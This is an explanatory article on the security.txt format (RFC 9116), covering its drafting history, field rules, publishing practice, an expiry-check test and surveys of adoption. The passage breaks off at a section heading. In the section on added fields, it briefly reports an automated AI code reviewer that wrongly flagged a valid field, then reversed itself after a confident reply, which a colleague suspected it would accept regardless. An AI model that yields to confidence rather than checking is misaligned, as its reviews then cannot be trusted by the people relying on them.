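# security.txt: publishing, measuring and using machine-readable security contact files

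## What security.txt is and how it became RFC 9116

security.txt is a short text file that an organisation puts at a fixed address on its website to tell outsiders how to report a security flaw. Edwin Foudil, a security researcher, proposed it in September 2017. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical specifications, published the format in April 2022 as RFC 9116, a number in the long-running series called Requests for Comments. It is the main example of a security contact file, meaning a file in a fixed place and format that gives the address for reporting security flaws.

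security.txt addresses an ordinary problem. Someone notices that a web shop shows one customer's orders to another and wants to tell the shop, but cannot work out whom to write to. A flaw like this, which somebody could use to do harm, is called a vulnerability, and the person or program that has found it and wants to report it is the finder. Foudil and Shafranovich (2022) use "researcher" for the same role in *A File Format to Aid in Security Vulnerability Disclosure*, the text of RFC 9116. Finders practise coordinated disclosure when they tell the owner privately so that the flaw can be fixed before it is publicised. Some organisations make this easier with a disclosure policy, a set of published rules on what outsiders may test, how to report and what to expect in return. Some also run a bug bounty, a programme that pays finders for valid reports. Foudil and Shafranovich warn that vulnerabilities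 may go unreported where an organisation offers no reporting channel.

The journalist Brian Krebs ran into the problem on the day he wrote about the format. Krebs (2021), in *Does Your Organization Have a Security.txt File?*, describes receiving stolen login details for the internal network of a large clothing retailer. He looked for a security.txt file and found none. He wrote to the retailer's security@ address, and the message bounced with a note about a block. He then tried the chief information officer, the only top executive there within his own LinkedIn network, and when he published he still did not know whether anyone had read it. (Stolen logins are strictly an incident and not a vulnerability. That difference later caused the format a good deal of trouble.)

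### Earlier ways of finding a contact

Krebs's second attempt relied on RFC 2142, a 1997 convention that sets standard mailbox names for common roles, including security@ followed by the organisation's domain. Its main appeal is that a finder can guess the address without looking anything up. Foudil and Shafranovich object that it provides one channel per domain, by email only, and gives the owner nowhere to publish disclosure practices. So the finder can't learn which language to write in, how to encrypt the report or what happens after sending it. A guessed address may also reach nobody, as Krebs found when his message bounced.

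A finder can also look up registration data through WHOIS, a public service that gives contacts for the holders of domain names, IP addresses and the numbered networks that make up the internet. Those contacts are meant for matters such as registration and complaints about abuse, such as spam, and the person who answers may work for a hosting company with no control over the website's code. Other RFCs describe contacts for internet service providers, incident response teams and site operators. Foudil and Shafranovich review these conventions and conclude that none lets a finder locate both a contact for vulnerability reports and the organisation's practices for handling them.

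That leaves searching the site by hand, through footers, help pages and press contacts, which is manageable for someone reporting one flaw on one site but not for someone whose scan has found the same flaw on thousands. Findlay and Abdou start from the second case in *Characterizing the Adoption of Security.txt Files And their Applications to Vulnerability Notification*. They cite earlier researchers who identified choosing the right contact as a chief source of friction in notification campaigns, in which a sender reports one kind of flaw to many affected organisations. A file at the same path on every site, in a format that a program can read, would help in both cases.

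### From four fields to an approved draft

Foudil told Krebs that the idea came out of conversations at DEF CON, a yearly security conference in Las Vegas, with people who were struggling to report flaws to vendors. His first draft, Foudil's *A Method for Web Security Policies* (2017), carries the date 10 September 2017 and runs to five pages. The file sat in the website's top-level directory and had four fields:

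- Contact, the only compulsory field, held an email address, a phone number or a link to a security page.
- Encryption linked to a key for encrypted messages.
- Disclosure took one of three values (Full, Partial or None) for the organisation's attitude to publication once it had resolved the problem.
- Acknowledgement linked to a page thanking finders.

The second version of *A Method for Web Security Policies* (Foudil, 2017), dated 3 December, dropped the Disclosure field after less than three months. It also added a Signature field for checking that a file was authentic, and moved the file to /.well-known/, a reserved directory where programs look for standard files. Foudil now also wanted copies in file systems and code repositories, and one on internal machines "to trigger incident response". Yakov Shafranovich of Nightwatch Cybersecurity joined as co-author for the third version, dated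 27 December (Foudil and Shafranovich, 2017). It kept the same title and added the Policy field, a link to the organisation's own rules. This field serves the same purpose as the old Disclosure field without reducing a policy to one word.

The security.txt draft never had a working group, though IETF documents often come from one. Participants in a session at the IETF's 101st meeting, in March 2018, agreed that an area director, a member of the steering group responsible for one subject, should sponsor it. Benjamin Kaduk became the sponsor, and Kathleen Moriarty, as shepherd, reviewed the text and followed the discussion. According to the IETF's document history for *A File Format to Aid in Security Vulnerability Disclosure*, the last call, the period for final comments from the whole IETF, concerned draft 08 and closed on 6 January 2020. It was open by 11 December 2019, when Hallam-Baker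 (2019) replied on the mailing list in *Last Call*.

Four more drafts followed. Foudil and Shafranovich (2020) posted draft 10 of *A File Format to Aid in Security Vulnerability* in August 2020. When the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG) took it up the following January, five of its members entered blocking objections. Several of these concerned the file-system idea. Barry Leiba, Roman Danyliw and Murray Kucherawy each asked which file a finder should use when one machine has several in different folders. Draft 11 dropped the file-system idea entirely, so the question no longer needed an answer.

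Alissa Cooper raised a more basic objection. She could not tell whether people or programs were supposed to read the file, because the draft prescribed the syntax of fields in detail but its formal grammar was not binding. Lars Eggert renewed her objection against draft 11 and withdrew it after draft 12 added wording on machine-parsability. RFC 9116 calls the format machine parsable and requires every file to follow the grammar. The IESG's approval notice of 9 July 2021, *Document Action* (2021), still describes a structure for human consumption only, but the text of the RFC is the better guide for anyone writing a parser.

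Robert Wilton worried that the machine-readable Expires field, which gives the date after which readers should stop trusting the file, could help attackers find websites whose owners had let the file lapse and might be lax about security in general. Leiba doubted that requiring a date had much value and noted that he could always enter 31 December 2525. The requirement stayed, and Foudil and Shafranovich defend it by saying that outdated details can send a vulnerability report to the wrong people and that having no file may be better than having a stale one.

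The IESG notice calls the document "rather contentious" and says the most debated point was that an attacker who controls a website can rewrite its security.txt and collect the reports. One participant suggested RDAP, a newer protocol for looking up registration data, as a better home for the contact. Paul Wouters opposed the file-based approach and still did when Moriarty went back to him, but she saw no reason to block publication over his objection. RFC 9116 responds to the concern about attackers by narrowing the file's purpose to vulnerability reports, and it advises against relying on the file to tell an organisation that somebody has already broken in. This reverses the 2017 line about triggering incident response and puts Krebs's stolen logins outside the intended use.

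The critics were right about the case they described. Their objection is weaker for an ordinary vulnerability, because the owner will usually still control the site when the finder arrives, though the finder cannot be certain of that from the file alone.

The RFC Editor's notice, *RFC 9116 on A File Format to Aid in Security Vulnerability Disclosure* (2022), announced publication on 27 April 2022. By then, the document had gone through thirteen drafts, numbered 00 to 12, and more than four and a half years had passed since Foudil's first version.

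### What "Informational" means

Many people call security.txt an internet standard, but by the IETF's definition it is not one and was not on the way to becoming one. The RFC Editor's notice gives its status as Informational and states that it "does not specify an Internet standard of any kind". Foudil had already marked his first draft as Informational. Moriarty explained in the IETF record that the document mainly describes a process built on existing standards, though she conceded that it also specifies a protocol and could have gone on the standards track. In 2021 Krebs described security.txt as a proposed standard still waiting for approval, although the IESG had approved the document two months earlier.

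Although RFC 9116 is labelled Informational, it went through public review, has the IESG's approval and represents the consensus of the IETF community. It uses the capitalised words MUST and SHOULD throughout, which made one IESG member, Éric Vyncke, uneasy in an Informational document. These words define a valid file for those who choose to publish one, but they don't require website owners to do so. Such a duty has to come from elsewhere, for example from a government directive.

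The format is now quite stable. The RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* page lists three records for RFC 9116, and the only verified one is editorial. New fields do not need a new RFC, because the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps a register of fields and adds to it after expert review. IANA's *security.txt Fields* already includes two that are not in RFC 9116: Bug-Bounty, which shows whether an organisation may pay finders, and CSAF, which links to security advisories in a machine-readable format. Every field added this way is optional, so an addition cannot invalidate a file already published.

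### The changes that broke earlier files

Publishers had no such protection while the drafts were changing. An Internet-Draft is valid for six months at most, and its front page carries a standard warning to treat it as work in progress. Organisations including Alphabet and Amazon published files anyway, and many did not update them as the rules changed. Findlay and Abdou identify six distinct versions among the thirteen drafts, of which five are incompatible with a later draft and the sixth is draft 12, the latest. (They call the drafts "RFC versions", so "RFC 12" in their paper is draft 12, not a published RFC.) Five changes separate the six versions, and the change log in draft 12, Foudil and Shafranovich's *security.txt* (2021), shows which draft introduced each change.

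| What changed | Old form | Last draft to allow it | Rule from the next draft on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and phone contacts | Bare address, such as security@example.com | 02 (December 2017) | Prefix required: mailto: or tel: |
| Signature | Separate field linking to a signature file | 04 (July 2018) | Signature wrapped around the text of the file itself |
| Web links | http or https | 05 | https only |
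| Expires | Absent, or present by choice | 09 | Compulsory |
| Date format in Expires | Email style: Fri, 31 Dec 2021 18:37:07 +0000 | 11 | ISO style: 2021-12-31T18:37:07Z |

Draft 02 deliberately allowed bare addresses, for ease of use and readability. Draft 03 required a prefix on them, which lets a program treat every contact as a URI. The Signature field was still there in draft 04, published in July 2018 as Foudil and Shafranovich's *A Method for Web Security Policies* (2018). That same month, Moriarty's *Review of draft-foudil-securitytxt* (2018) called for the draft to require TLS, the encryption behind https, for access to the file. Draft 06 of *A Method for Web Security Policies* made https compulsory in April 2019.

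The Expires field affected more files than any other change. It did not exist before draft 09, so every file that strictly followed an earlier draft became invalid with draft 10 in August 2020. Draft 12 changed the date format in May 2021, so Expires lines that organisations had added earlier that year, following the draft then current, were in the wrong format.

A person can still find the contact in a file that predates the five changes, because a bare email address or an old-style date is easy to read. A program that applies the final rules strictly may reject the whole file over either, so the changes matter most to people who count files or send reports in bulk. When Findlay and Abdou crawled a million popular domains at the end of 2021, the vast majority of the files they found followed outdated drafts, some more than three years old. They assigned each file to the highest version whose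 rules it satisfied. A file written the day before the crawl but lacking an Expires line would therefore be classed under an older draft, so "outdated" describes a file's form and not necessarily its age.

Their list of breaking changes omits the renaming of Foudil's Acknowledgement field to Acknowledgments in RFC 9116. Under the RFC, programs should ignore fields they do not support, so a program can skip the old spelling without any error, and the finder never sees the link.

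Some of the sample files in the drafts contained errors. The sample in draft 02 labels the link to the security policy "Encryption". Leiba pointed out that the samples in draft 10 lacked the Expires field, which that draft required.

### A minimal example

A file that follows RFC 9116 can be as short as this:

```
Contact: mailto:security@example.com
Expires: 2027-06-30T12:00:00Z
Preferred-Languages: en
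```

The first line shows the finder where to send the report, and the second gives the date and time after which nobody should rely on the file. Both are required. The optional third line gives English as the preferred language for reports. The sample files in RFC 9116 look much the same but expire on 31 December 2021, almost four months before the RFC was published, so anyone who copies one without changing the date publishes an expired file.

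## Writing and publishing a valid file

A valid file needs only two lines, Contact and Expires, so most of a publisher's work is deciding what to put in them, which optional fields to add and where to serve the file. Each line consists of a field name, a colon, a space and a value. Field names are not case-sensitive, blank lines are allowed, and any line that starts with # is a comment. A publisher with two email addresses writes two Contact lines, because a line may hold only one value (Preferred-Languages is the exception). Every line must end with a line break, including the last one. Some text editors omit the final line break, and PyPI's *SecTXT*, the page for a free Python validator, lists a missing line break among the errors the program reports.

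RFC 9116 defines eight fields:

| Field | What it holds | Required | Can it appear more than once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Email address, telephone number or web page for reports | Yes | Yes, in order of preference |
| Expires | Date and time after which nobody should rely on the file | Yes | No |
| Encryption | Link to a key for encrypting reports | No | Yes |
| Policy | Link to the disclosure policy | No | Yes |
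| Preferred-Languages | Languages in which the team would like reports | No | No, but one line can list several languages |
| Acknowledgments | Link to a page thanking finders | No | Yes |
| Hiring | Link to the organisation's security jobs | No | Yes |
| Canonical | Web address where the file belongs | No | Yes |

Contact lines are ranked, with the preferred channel first. Foudil and Shafranovich give all the listed languages equal priority, regardless of order. The order of the fields doesn't matter either. Read literally, the formal grammar puts Contact before Expires and Expires before Preferred-Languages, and only a comment inside the grammar overrides this. Following that order has no downside, and it lets even a parser generated directly from the grammar read the file.

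### Choosing the first contact

The Contact value has to be a URI, an address that begins with a scheme such as mailto: for email, tel: for a telephone number or https: for a web page. In the RFC's sample, a plus sign in an email address appears as %2B.

Email is easiest for the finder, who needs no account and can attach whatever the report requires. It also suits notification campaigns, since a program can send messages to an address without a person filling anything in. The RFC recommends conventional role names, such as security@. A shared mailbox also remains available after the person who set it up leaves. *Django* (Johnson, 2026), a guide for users of that web framework, lists departing staff and deleted mailboxes among the reasons contact details go out of date.

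A web form can include fields for the details the team always needs, such as the affected page and the steps to reproduce the flaw. HTTPS protects the report on its way to the server, so the publisher doesn't have to manage an encryption key. But automated senders can rarely use a form, and some human finders will also give up if it rejects attachments or requires a customer number.

A bounty platform such as HackerOne gives the team a ready-made place to receive and discuss reports, though finders usually have to register there. Cloudflare, which runs a large content delivery network, had described its HackerOne programme on its website since about 2014, but finders still wrote to its support staff or approached its social media team. Haynes explains in *Deploying security.txt* that the support staff sent finders to the disclosure page, which directed them to HackerOne. If the Contact line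 links directly to the platform, finders who look at the file can skip these steps.

An organisation can use a platform without paying for reports. The curl project, which maintains a widely used data transfer program, ended its bug bounty at the end of January 2026 and moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time. It returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards, and *curl security moves again* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) calls the move to GitHub a mistake. One project's experience doesn't settle which platform is better, but it does suggest deciding about rewards separately from the reporting channel. A publisher who changes channels has to update the Contact line on the same day.

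Most organisations can sensibly list their preferred form or platform on the first line and a security@ address on the second, so that a finder who can't use the first option can still send an email. A small team may do better to list only the address, because someone has to monitor every channel in the file.

### How far ahead to set Expires

RFC 9116 recommends an expiry date less than a year away. A file dated 2031 is still valid, and SecTXT's PyPI page lists a distant date under recommendations, not errors. A near date limits how long a contact address that no longer works can look current. But it also means more frequent renewals, which the publisher may forget, and finders are supposed to disregard the contact once the date has passed, even if it still works. Someone who renews by hand might choose ten or eleven months. *Update security.txt for end date and add some more fields* (Fenzi,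 2026), a change merged for the Fedora Linux project on 12 March 2026, set the date to 10 February 2027, about eleven months later.

Other publishers let software write the date. Cloudflare's script set it to 365 days after each deployment, and postmarketOS's *security.txt: update expires date automatically* describes a change that sets it to six months after each build of the website, because the project expects to rebuild far more often than that. The date then never lapses while the site is active, but it shows only that somebody rebuilt the site recently. Johnson values Expires because it makes the owner confirm from time to time that the details are still right, and automatic renewal removes that prompt. A site rebuilt every week can have a current date even if its contact mailbox closed two years ago. Automatic dates are therefore risky unless the team tests its contacts on a separate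 schedule.

Anyone who copies the Cloudflare script also needs to change its date format. Haynes wrote it when security.txt was still a draft, and it produces the email-style date that RFC 9116 no longer allows.

The date in the RFC's own sample ends in a lower-case z, which marks Coordinated Universal Time. A reader reported in December 2022 that the letter must be a capital. The RFC Editor still lists the erratum as reported and has not ruled on it. A capital Z is correct in either case.

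### Whether to offer an encryption key

Foudil and Shafranovich recommend encryption wherever the contact is an email address, since a report may describe an unfixed flaw in enough detail for a stranger to exploit it. The key itself must not appear in the file. Instead, the Encryption field contains a link to the key, which can be a web address, a DNS record or the key's fingerprint.

The main drawback of offering an encryption key is the upkeep. Somebody has to protect the private key, replace the key before it expires and make sure that everyone who reads the mailbox can decrypt messages. Cloudflare's team had already had to extend its key's expiry date by the time Haynes described the project. If a team loses its private key, it can't read the reports that finders encrypt for it. An organisation should offer a key if it can maintain one. Otherwise, it should leave out the Encryption field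 and list an https form as its first contact.

### What the linked policy should add

security.txt has no field for the rules of testing, and the RFC asks publishers to put the scope and details of their process in the page that Policy links to. Permission is the most important of these. The presence of a security.txt file neither grants nor refuses permission to test the site, and a finder who wants to know has to read the policy. A useful policy therefore names the systems and products that outsiders may test and the methods they must avoid. It should also cover how soon the team will reply, when the finder may publish and whether there is a reward.

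Many policies include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against finders who follow the rules. Drafting one normally needs a lawyer, which may be why some organisations publish only a contact. The disclose.io project publishes open disclosure templates, and its home page, *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards & Tools*, describes tools that reduce this work. One of them, Policymaker, generates a policy, safe-harbour wording and a security.txt file together. The project says lawyers have reviewed its safe-harbour framework, but an organisation still has to check that the text matches what it is willing to allow.

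RFC 9116 forbids security.txt from linking to a policy, encryption key or any other file in the /.well-known/ directory, where security.txt itself is stored, unless IANA has registered the file's name. The PHP validator *spaze / security-txt* warns about such links, according to its Packagist page. Publishers can avoid the problem by using an ordinary address such as https://example.com/disclosure-policy.

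### The remaining optional fields

The Preferred-Languages field takes standard, comma-separated language tags, such as en for English or nl for Dutch. Without it, finders may assume English, so the field matters most to teams that prefer reports in another language. It should list only languages that someone on the team reads well enough to follow a technical argument.

The Acknowledgments field links to a page of thanks, which gives finders some public credit and takes the organisation little effort. Each entry in the RFC's sample page lists a date, a name and a type of flaw, such as "SQL injection". Foudil and Shafranovich advise against publishing much more than that, because details could help with a later attack. The Hiring field is harmless but doesn't help get a report delivered.

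Canonical needs more care, because a finder should not trust the file if the field is present but doesn't list the address the file was fetched from. Leaving the field out is better than getting it wrong. The RFC recommends signing the file digitally, and Canonical is most useful in a signed file because the signature then covers the address as well as the contacts. Packagist's page advises signing the file on a separate machine and uploading the result, so that the private key never reaches the web server.

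The RFC also contradicts itself on line breaks in signed files. Its text allows both Windows and Unix line breaks, but its grammar requires Windows line breaks in the lines that surround a signed message. A reader reported the contradiction in December 2023, and the RFC Editor has not verified that erratum either. An unsigned file can use either style.

### Serving the file

The file belongs at the well-known path, so a finder interested in example.com requests https://example.com/.well-known/security.txt. The server must deliver it over HTTPS, and SecTXT treats an invalid certificate as an error. The server must also label it as plain text in UTF-8, the usual encoding for text on the web, which it does with this header:

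```
Content-Type: text/plain; charset=utf-8
```

Web software doesn't always send the whole header by default. Django's file response, for example, omits the charset, so Johnson adds it by hand. SecTXT accepts a header without a charset and flags only a wrong one, but the RFC specifies utf-8, so sending it is safer. SecTXT also reports an error if the file begins with a byte-order mark, an invisible character that some editors insert.

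Johnson's code also exempts the file from the site's login requirement, so a finder without an account can still read the contact details. It also lets browsers and content delivery networks keep a copy for five minutes, which takes some load off the server if a scanner requests the file repeatedly and still lets a correction through quickly.

RFC 9116 keeps the original top-level location, /security.txt, only for compatibility. A file that exists only there fails SecTXT's check, and if both locations have a file, the one under /.well-known/ takes precedence. Supporting the old location still helps people who use older tools or look there out of habit. The best way to support it is to redirect /security.txt to the well-known path, because two separate copies can end up with different contents.

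### Which hosts and products a file covers

A security.txt file covers only the host that serves it. A file on example.com does not cover subdomains such as shop.example.com or api.example.com, and a file on shop.example.com does not cover example.com. www.example.com needs its own file, even if it shows the same pages as example.com. An IP address also counts as a separate host.

The file may, however, cover products and services. If the retailer also sells a smart doorbell, it can use the file on example.com to say where to report flaws in the doorbell's software. None of the eight fields lists products, so the linked policy should say that it covers the doorbell.

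The rule is strict, and inconvenient for an organisation with hundreds of hosts. It has a good reason, though: different companies often run different subdomains, and a report about a shop that an outside firm operates may need to go to that firm. The simplest way to comply is to serve one identical file from every host, with a Canonical line for each, as Johnson suggests. For the retailer, the end of that file would be:

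```
Canonical: https://example.com/.well-known/security.txt
Canonical: https://shop.example.com/.well-known/security.txt
Canonical: https://api.example.com/.well-known/security.txt
```

Canonical lines do not extend the file's reach by themselves. If only example.com serves the file, the shop remains uncovered. A company that sends all its traffic through one load balancer or delivery network can add the path there once, so individual teams don't have to add it themselves.

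The other hosts can instead redirect to a central file, which leaves one copy to maintain. RFC 9116 allows this but tells finders to examine redirects, because an attacker could have set them up. When a file has a Canonical field, SecTXT requires it to match the first or last address in the redirect chain. The central file should list the address of every host that redirects to it, because a stricter reader may check only the address the finder first requested.

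A newer proposal would put the contact in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that translates domain names into network addresses. John Carroll and Casey Ellis created DNS Security TXT for the disclose.io project in 2021. The owner of example.com adds text records under _security.example.com that give a contact, an expiry date and optionally a policy for the whole domain. The retailer would not need a separate file on each host, but few finders are likely to look there yet. *DNS Security TXT, Five Years On* (2026) reports a July 2026 sweep of the million most popular domains and a directory of disclosure programmes, which found the records at 181 domains, 73 of them in an older location that the proposal is phasing out. The project recommends publishing both the records and security.txt, and keeping them consistent.

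On a shared host, a customer may be able to take over the security.txt address for the whole service. If each customer gets a page at example.com/ followed by a username they choose, a customer who registers the name "security.txt" gets the old top-level address. They could publish a private email address there and collect reports about everyone's pages. A customer who can create files under /.well-known/ could do the same at the main address. The operator should therefore reserve both locations before opening registration, even if it has no plans to publish a file. The risk is smaller where each customer has a separate subdomain, because a file there covers only that subdomain.

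### Fields added since the RFC

Anyone can ask IANA to register another field. The request must give the field's name, a short description, whether the field may appear more than once, its status, who controls later changes and any document that defines it. Two experts, currently Foudil and Shafranovich, then judge whether the field would be useful and whether it fits accepted practice in vulnerability disclosure.

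OASIS, a standards body, went through this process for CSAF, its format for machine-readable security advisories. Stefan Hagen filed the request on behalf of the CSAF committee, which had approved it in March 2022, the month before RFC 9116 came out. The proposed entry in OASIS's *IANA requests background* gives the field's name, CSAF, and describes it as a link to a file called provider-metadata.json. OASIS announced the registration in February 2023 and noted that CSAF was the first field added to the original eight. The field is useful only to organisations that publish CSAF advisories, mostly makers of software and equipment.

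IANA last updated the register on 7 March 2026, and it now has ten fields. The tenth, Bug-Bounty, may appear once and takes the value True or False. Fedora, which pays no bounties, added "Bug-Bounty: False" in its March 2026 update, together with a link to a policy page, in the hope of receiving fewer requests for money. An automated AI reviewer called the line a major bug that violated RFC 9116. Fenzi replied with a link to the IANA register, and the reviewer's second report accepted the field. (A colleague suspected that it would have accepted any confident reply.)

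The reviewer's first report was wrong even without the register, because the grammar in RFC 9116 allows a field of any name with any text as its value. An invented field therefore can't make a file invalid, though probably no one will read it. SecTXT issues a notification for an unknown field, which is useful mainly because the field may be a misspelled standard field.

### A flawed draft, corrected

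Suppose the retailer's web team writes this draft in December 2026 and plans to serve it at https://example.com/.well-known/security.txt:

```
Contact: security@example.com
Expires: Thu, 30 Sep 2027 12:00:00 +0000
Preferred-Languages: en
Preferred-Languages: nl
Policy: http://example.com/disclosure-policy
Canonical: https://example.com/security.txt
```

A person could use this file without much trouble, but it breaks the rules in five places.

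| Field | What is wrong | Corrected line |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | The address has no scheme | `Contact: mailto:security@example.com` |
| Expires | The date is in the email style of the old drafts | `Expires: 2027-09-30T12:00:00Z` |
| Preferred-Languages | The field appears twice | `Preferred-Languages: en, nl` |
| Policy | The link uses http | `Policy: https://example.com/disclosure-policy` |
| Canonical | The address is the old top-level one, and the team will serve the file elsewhere | `Canonical: https://example.com/.well-known/security.txt` |

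The team should check that the policy page works over https before changing the link. SecTXT can find the errors in the first four fields by checking a file on the team's own computer. It reports the Canonical error only when it fetches the file from the live site, because that error depends on the file's address. SecTXT will still recommend adding an encryption key and a signature to the corrected file, but the file is valid without them.

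People without a command line can use the free test at Internet.nl, a Dutch site that checks websites for modern internet standards. The site added security.txt to its website test in October 2022 (Internet.nl, 2022).

### Checking the date automatically

The corrected file will expire on 30 September 2027 unless somebody renews it. The team can add a test to its build process, the series of automated steps that prepares a new version of the site. This one is in Python (version 3.11 or later) and fails when 30 days or fewer remain:

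```python
from datetime import datetime, timedelta, timezone
from pathlib import Path

FILE = Path("public/.well-known/security.txt")

def test_security_txt_expiry():
    lines = FILE.read_text(encoding="utf-8").splitlines()
    dates = [line.split(":", 1)[1].strip() for line in lines
             if line.lower().startswith("expires:")]
    assert len(dates) == 1, "There must be exactly one Expires line"

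    left = datetime.fromisoformat(dates[0]) - datetime.now(timezone.utc)
    assert left > timedelta(days=30), "Check every contact, then renew Expires"
    assert left < timedelta(days=365), "Expires should be under a year away"
```

The test finds the Expires line, checks that there is only one and compares its date with the current time. With the retailer's file, the test starts to fail on 31 August 2027, which leaves a month to confirm the details and publish a new date. The last line of the test enforces the RFC's recommendation, and a team that has chosen a longer period can delete it.

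Johnson argues against a test of this kind because it starts failing on an arbitrary day and holds up people working on something else. His alternative is a check that prints a warning whenever a developer runs one of Django's usual commands, without stopping the command. The objection is fair, but developers can ignore a warning for months. Running the test in a daily scheduled job, separate from the main build, avoids both problems because a failure is hard to miss and blocks nobody. The job also covers a site that nobody has rebuilt for a year, where a test in the build would not run.

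Ready-made tools do much the same for the published file. The PHP validator on Packagist takes a number of days as an option and warns when the file will expire sooner than that. In strict mode every warning becomes a failure, so a missing redirect from the old location will also stop the job. Teams that already monitor their servers with Nagios or Icinga can use the *check_securitytxt* script on Icinga Exchange, which has separate thresholds for warnings and critical alerts. Its example sets them at seven and three days, which leaves little time if the person who has to confirm the contacts is on holiday. For WordPress sites, SIDN's *Registrars' Association publishes security.txt plugin for WordPress* describes a plug-in that creates the file and reminds the owner as the expiry date approaches.

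These tools can check the expiry date but not whether anyone reads the mailbox. Before renewing the file, the person responsible should send a test message to each address, submit the form if there is one, open every link and confirm that a colleague received the messages.

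## Counting how many sites have one

In the most recent large surveys, between 1% and 2% of websites published a security.txt file. Among the hundred most popular sites, more than 10% already had one in 2020. Nobody keeps a register of these files, so each figure comes from a crawler, a program that requests the file from a long list of sites and counts the usable replies. Whoever runs the crawler must decide which sites to try, where on each site to look, which replies to reject, and whether 50 domains that share one file count as 50 or as one. These decisions can change the result more than several years of real growth would.

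### From two million requests to 4,864 domains

Most surveys start from a top-site list, a ranking of popular domains. Findlay and Abdou used the first million domains from Tranco, a list designed to resist manipulation. In 2021, Tranco combined three other rankings (Alexa, Majestic and Umbrella). They used an archived edition from October and November 2021, so anyone can repeat the crawl on the same domains. Their crawler tried both the well-known path and the old top-level location on each domain, making 2 million HTTPS requests.

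The crawl took just under two hours on an ordinary computer. A crawler that opens too many connections at once or gives up too quickly will miss slow sites and record them as having no file, so Findlay and Abdou began with cautious settings and sped up in steps while checking how many files the crawler still found. They settled on up to 512 simultaneous requests and a ten-second limit for each connection. They then repeated the crawl daily from 28 November to 5 December 2021, saw no significant difference between the days, and reported the last day's results.

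Very few of the requests produced a usable file:

| Stage | Number left | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | 2,000,000 | |
| Server replied | 1,380,000 | 383,000 failed requests (DNS errors, timeouts, refused connections) and 237,000 protocol errors, nearly all of them TLS faults |
| Reply marked as a success | 214,000 | 1,080,000 "not found" replies, plus other errors |
| Plain text | 8,300 | 206,000 replies in other formats, mostly web pages |
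| Valid file | 5,800 | 2,500 texts that the parser rejected |
| Domains with a valid file | 4,864 | Second copies on the same domain |

The drop from 214,000 to 8,300 matters most to survey designers. A web server should answer a request for a missing page with the status code 404, but many servers send an ordinary web page with a success code, usually 200. If Findlay and Abdou had relied on status codes alone, they would have counted a file at more than one address in ten.

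The 2022 edition of the Web Almanac, a regular report on the state of the web, counted every reply with code 200 as a security.txt file, including error pages. The 2024 edition's *Security* chapter counts only text files. The share of counted files with an Expires line rose from 2.3% to 47.9%, and the chapter attributes most of the rise to the new method, since error pages have no Expires line. For the 2025 edition's *Security* chapter, a crawler requested an address under /.well-known/ that should never exist, and about 17% of desktop sites still reported success.

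Rejecting every reply without a plain-text label also excludes some genuine files, because some servers mislabel them. The monitoring service URIports found this fault at 3% of the domains with a file in its 2024 count, *Security.txt Adoption and Frequent Implementation Mistakes*. This loss is small compared with the 206,000 replies that the same filter removed for Findlay and Abdou.

The last filter was a parser that accepted a file if it met the rules of any draft. Many of the 2,500 texts that failed had nothing to do with security.txt, but some were real attempts. Amazon's file at the top-level location failed because one line held a web address with no field name, though a person could have understood it easily. Amazon was number 18 on the list, so an error in one line can exclude even one of the biggest sites from a count.

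Removing second copies left 4,864 domains, or 0.49% of the million. Of these, 1,624 were in the top 100,000 (1.6% of that group) and 3,240 were in the other 900,000 (0.36%). The paper also gives 0.29%, but that is the share of requests that returned a valid file, and the share of domains is the one to quote.

### Results by rank, and why a steady share can hide growth

For *Who You Gonna Call?*, Poteat and Li (2021) had already crawled the Alexa top 100,000 every seven days from 29 January 2020 to 19 April 2021, apart from a six-week break in November and December 2020. Their crawler sent four requests to each domain, trying both locations over HTTP and HTTPS, and identified itself as Chrome. Of the files it found, 6.2% were available only over HTTP, so a crawler that followed the HTTPS rule would have missed them.

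Poteat and Li did not require a valid file. They looked for text that matched the format and its field names, then checked 100 texts that the program had accepted and 100 that it had rejected, and found no mistakes. (A check of that size can still miss an error rate of 2% or 3%.) The results depended heavily on rank:

| Group of sites | Share with a file, January 2020 to April 2021 |
|---|---|
| Top 100 | Mostly 11–16% |
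| Top 1,000 | 8–10% |
| Top 10,000 | 3–4% |
| Top 100,000 | About 1% |

Each site in the top 100 is one percentage point, so the difference between 11% and 16% is only five sites. Poteat and Li suggest that highly ranked sites have more staff for security and more to lose. In a later survey, *Measuring Adoption of Security Mechanisms in the HTTPS Ecosystem*, Hitch and Bell (2023) scanned the Tranco top million daily from November 2020 to January 2022 and also found that security.txt was more common among highly ranked sites. The share in their top 100 peaked at over 18%, while the share for the whole million was 0.5% in January 2022.

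The shares in Poteat and Li's survey hardly changed over the 15 months, but sites may still have been adopting the format. Poteat and Li downloaded a new list every week, so if a site published a file and then dropped out of the top 100,000, a site without one could take its place and leave the share unchanged. To find out whether individual sites were adopting the format, they went back to the sites and ranks in their first crawl and followed only those. But the crawler had only visited sites on the current list, so it stopped collecting data on any site that dropped off.

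They dealt with the missing sites through survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use when patients leave a trial before it ends. The "event" is usually a death, and here it is the first appearance of a security.txt file. Their estimate, known as Kaplan–Meier, uses each site for as long as the crawler could see it. For every crawl it takes the number of sites that have just adopted (d) and divides it by the number still under observation without a file (n):

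```
share adopted = 1 - (1 - d1/n1) x (1 - d2/n2) x ... 
```

Suppose 1,000 sites start without a file. Two add one in the first week, 200 of the others then leave the list, and two of the remaining 798 add one in the second week. Dividing the four adopters by 1,000 gives 0.4%, but that assumes none of the 200 missing sites adopted in the second week. Leaving those sites out gives four out of 800, or 0.5%, but ignores the week in which the crawler saw them without a file. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 1 − (998/1,000 × 796/798), or about 0.45%.

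With this method, Poteat and Li found that sites were adopting security.txt slowly, and that higher-ranked sites were adopting it faster. The estimate is probably a little high, because it assumes that sites which leave the list keep adopting at the same rate as those that stay. Sites usually leave because they have become less popular, and less popular sites adopt less often. Of all the sites that had a file at any point during the study, 5.2% removed it while remaining online.

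Scott Helme has crawled the top million sites for about a decade. *Top 1 Million Analysis November 2021* (Helme, 2021) reports fewer sites with a security.txt file than the analysis published more than 18 months earlier, although the number had risen among higher-ranked sites. Helme offers no explanation. Turnover in the lower part of the list could produce such a fall even if few owners deleted their files, and a count of the sites listed on a given day can't distinguish turnover from deletion.

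### Domains, files and organisations

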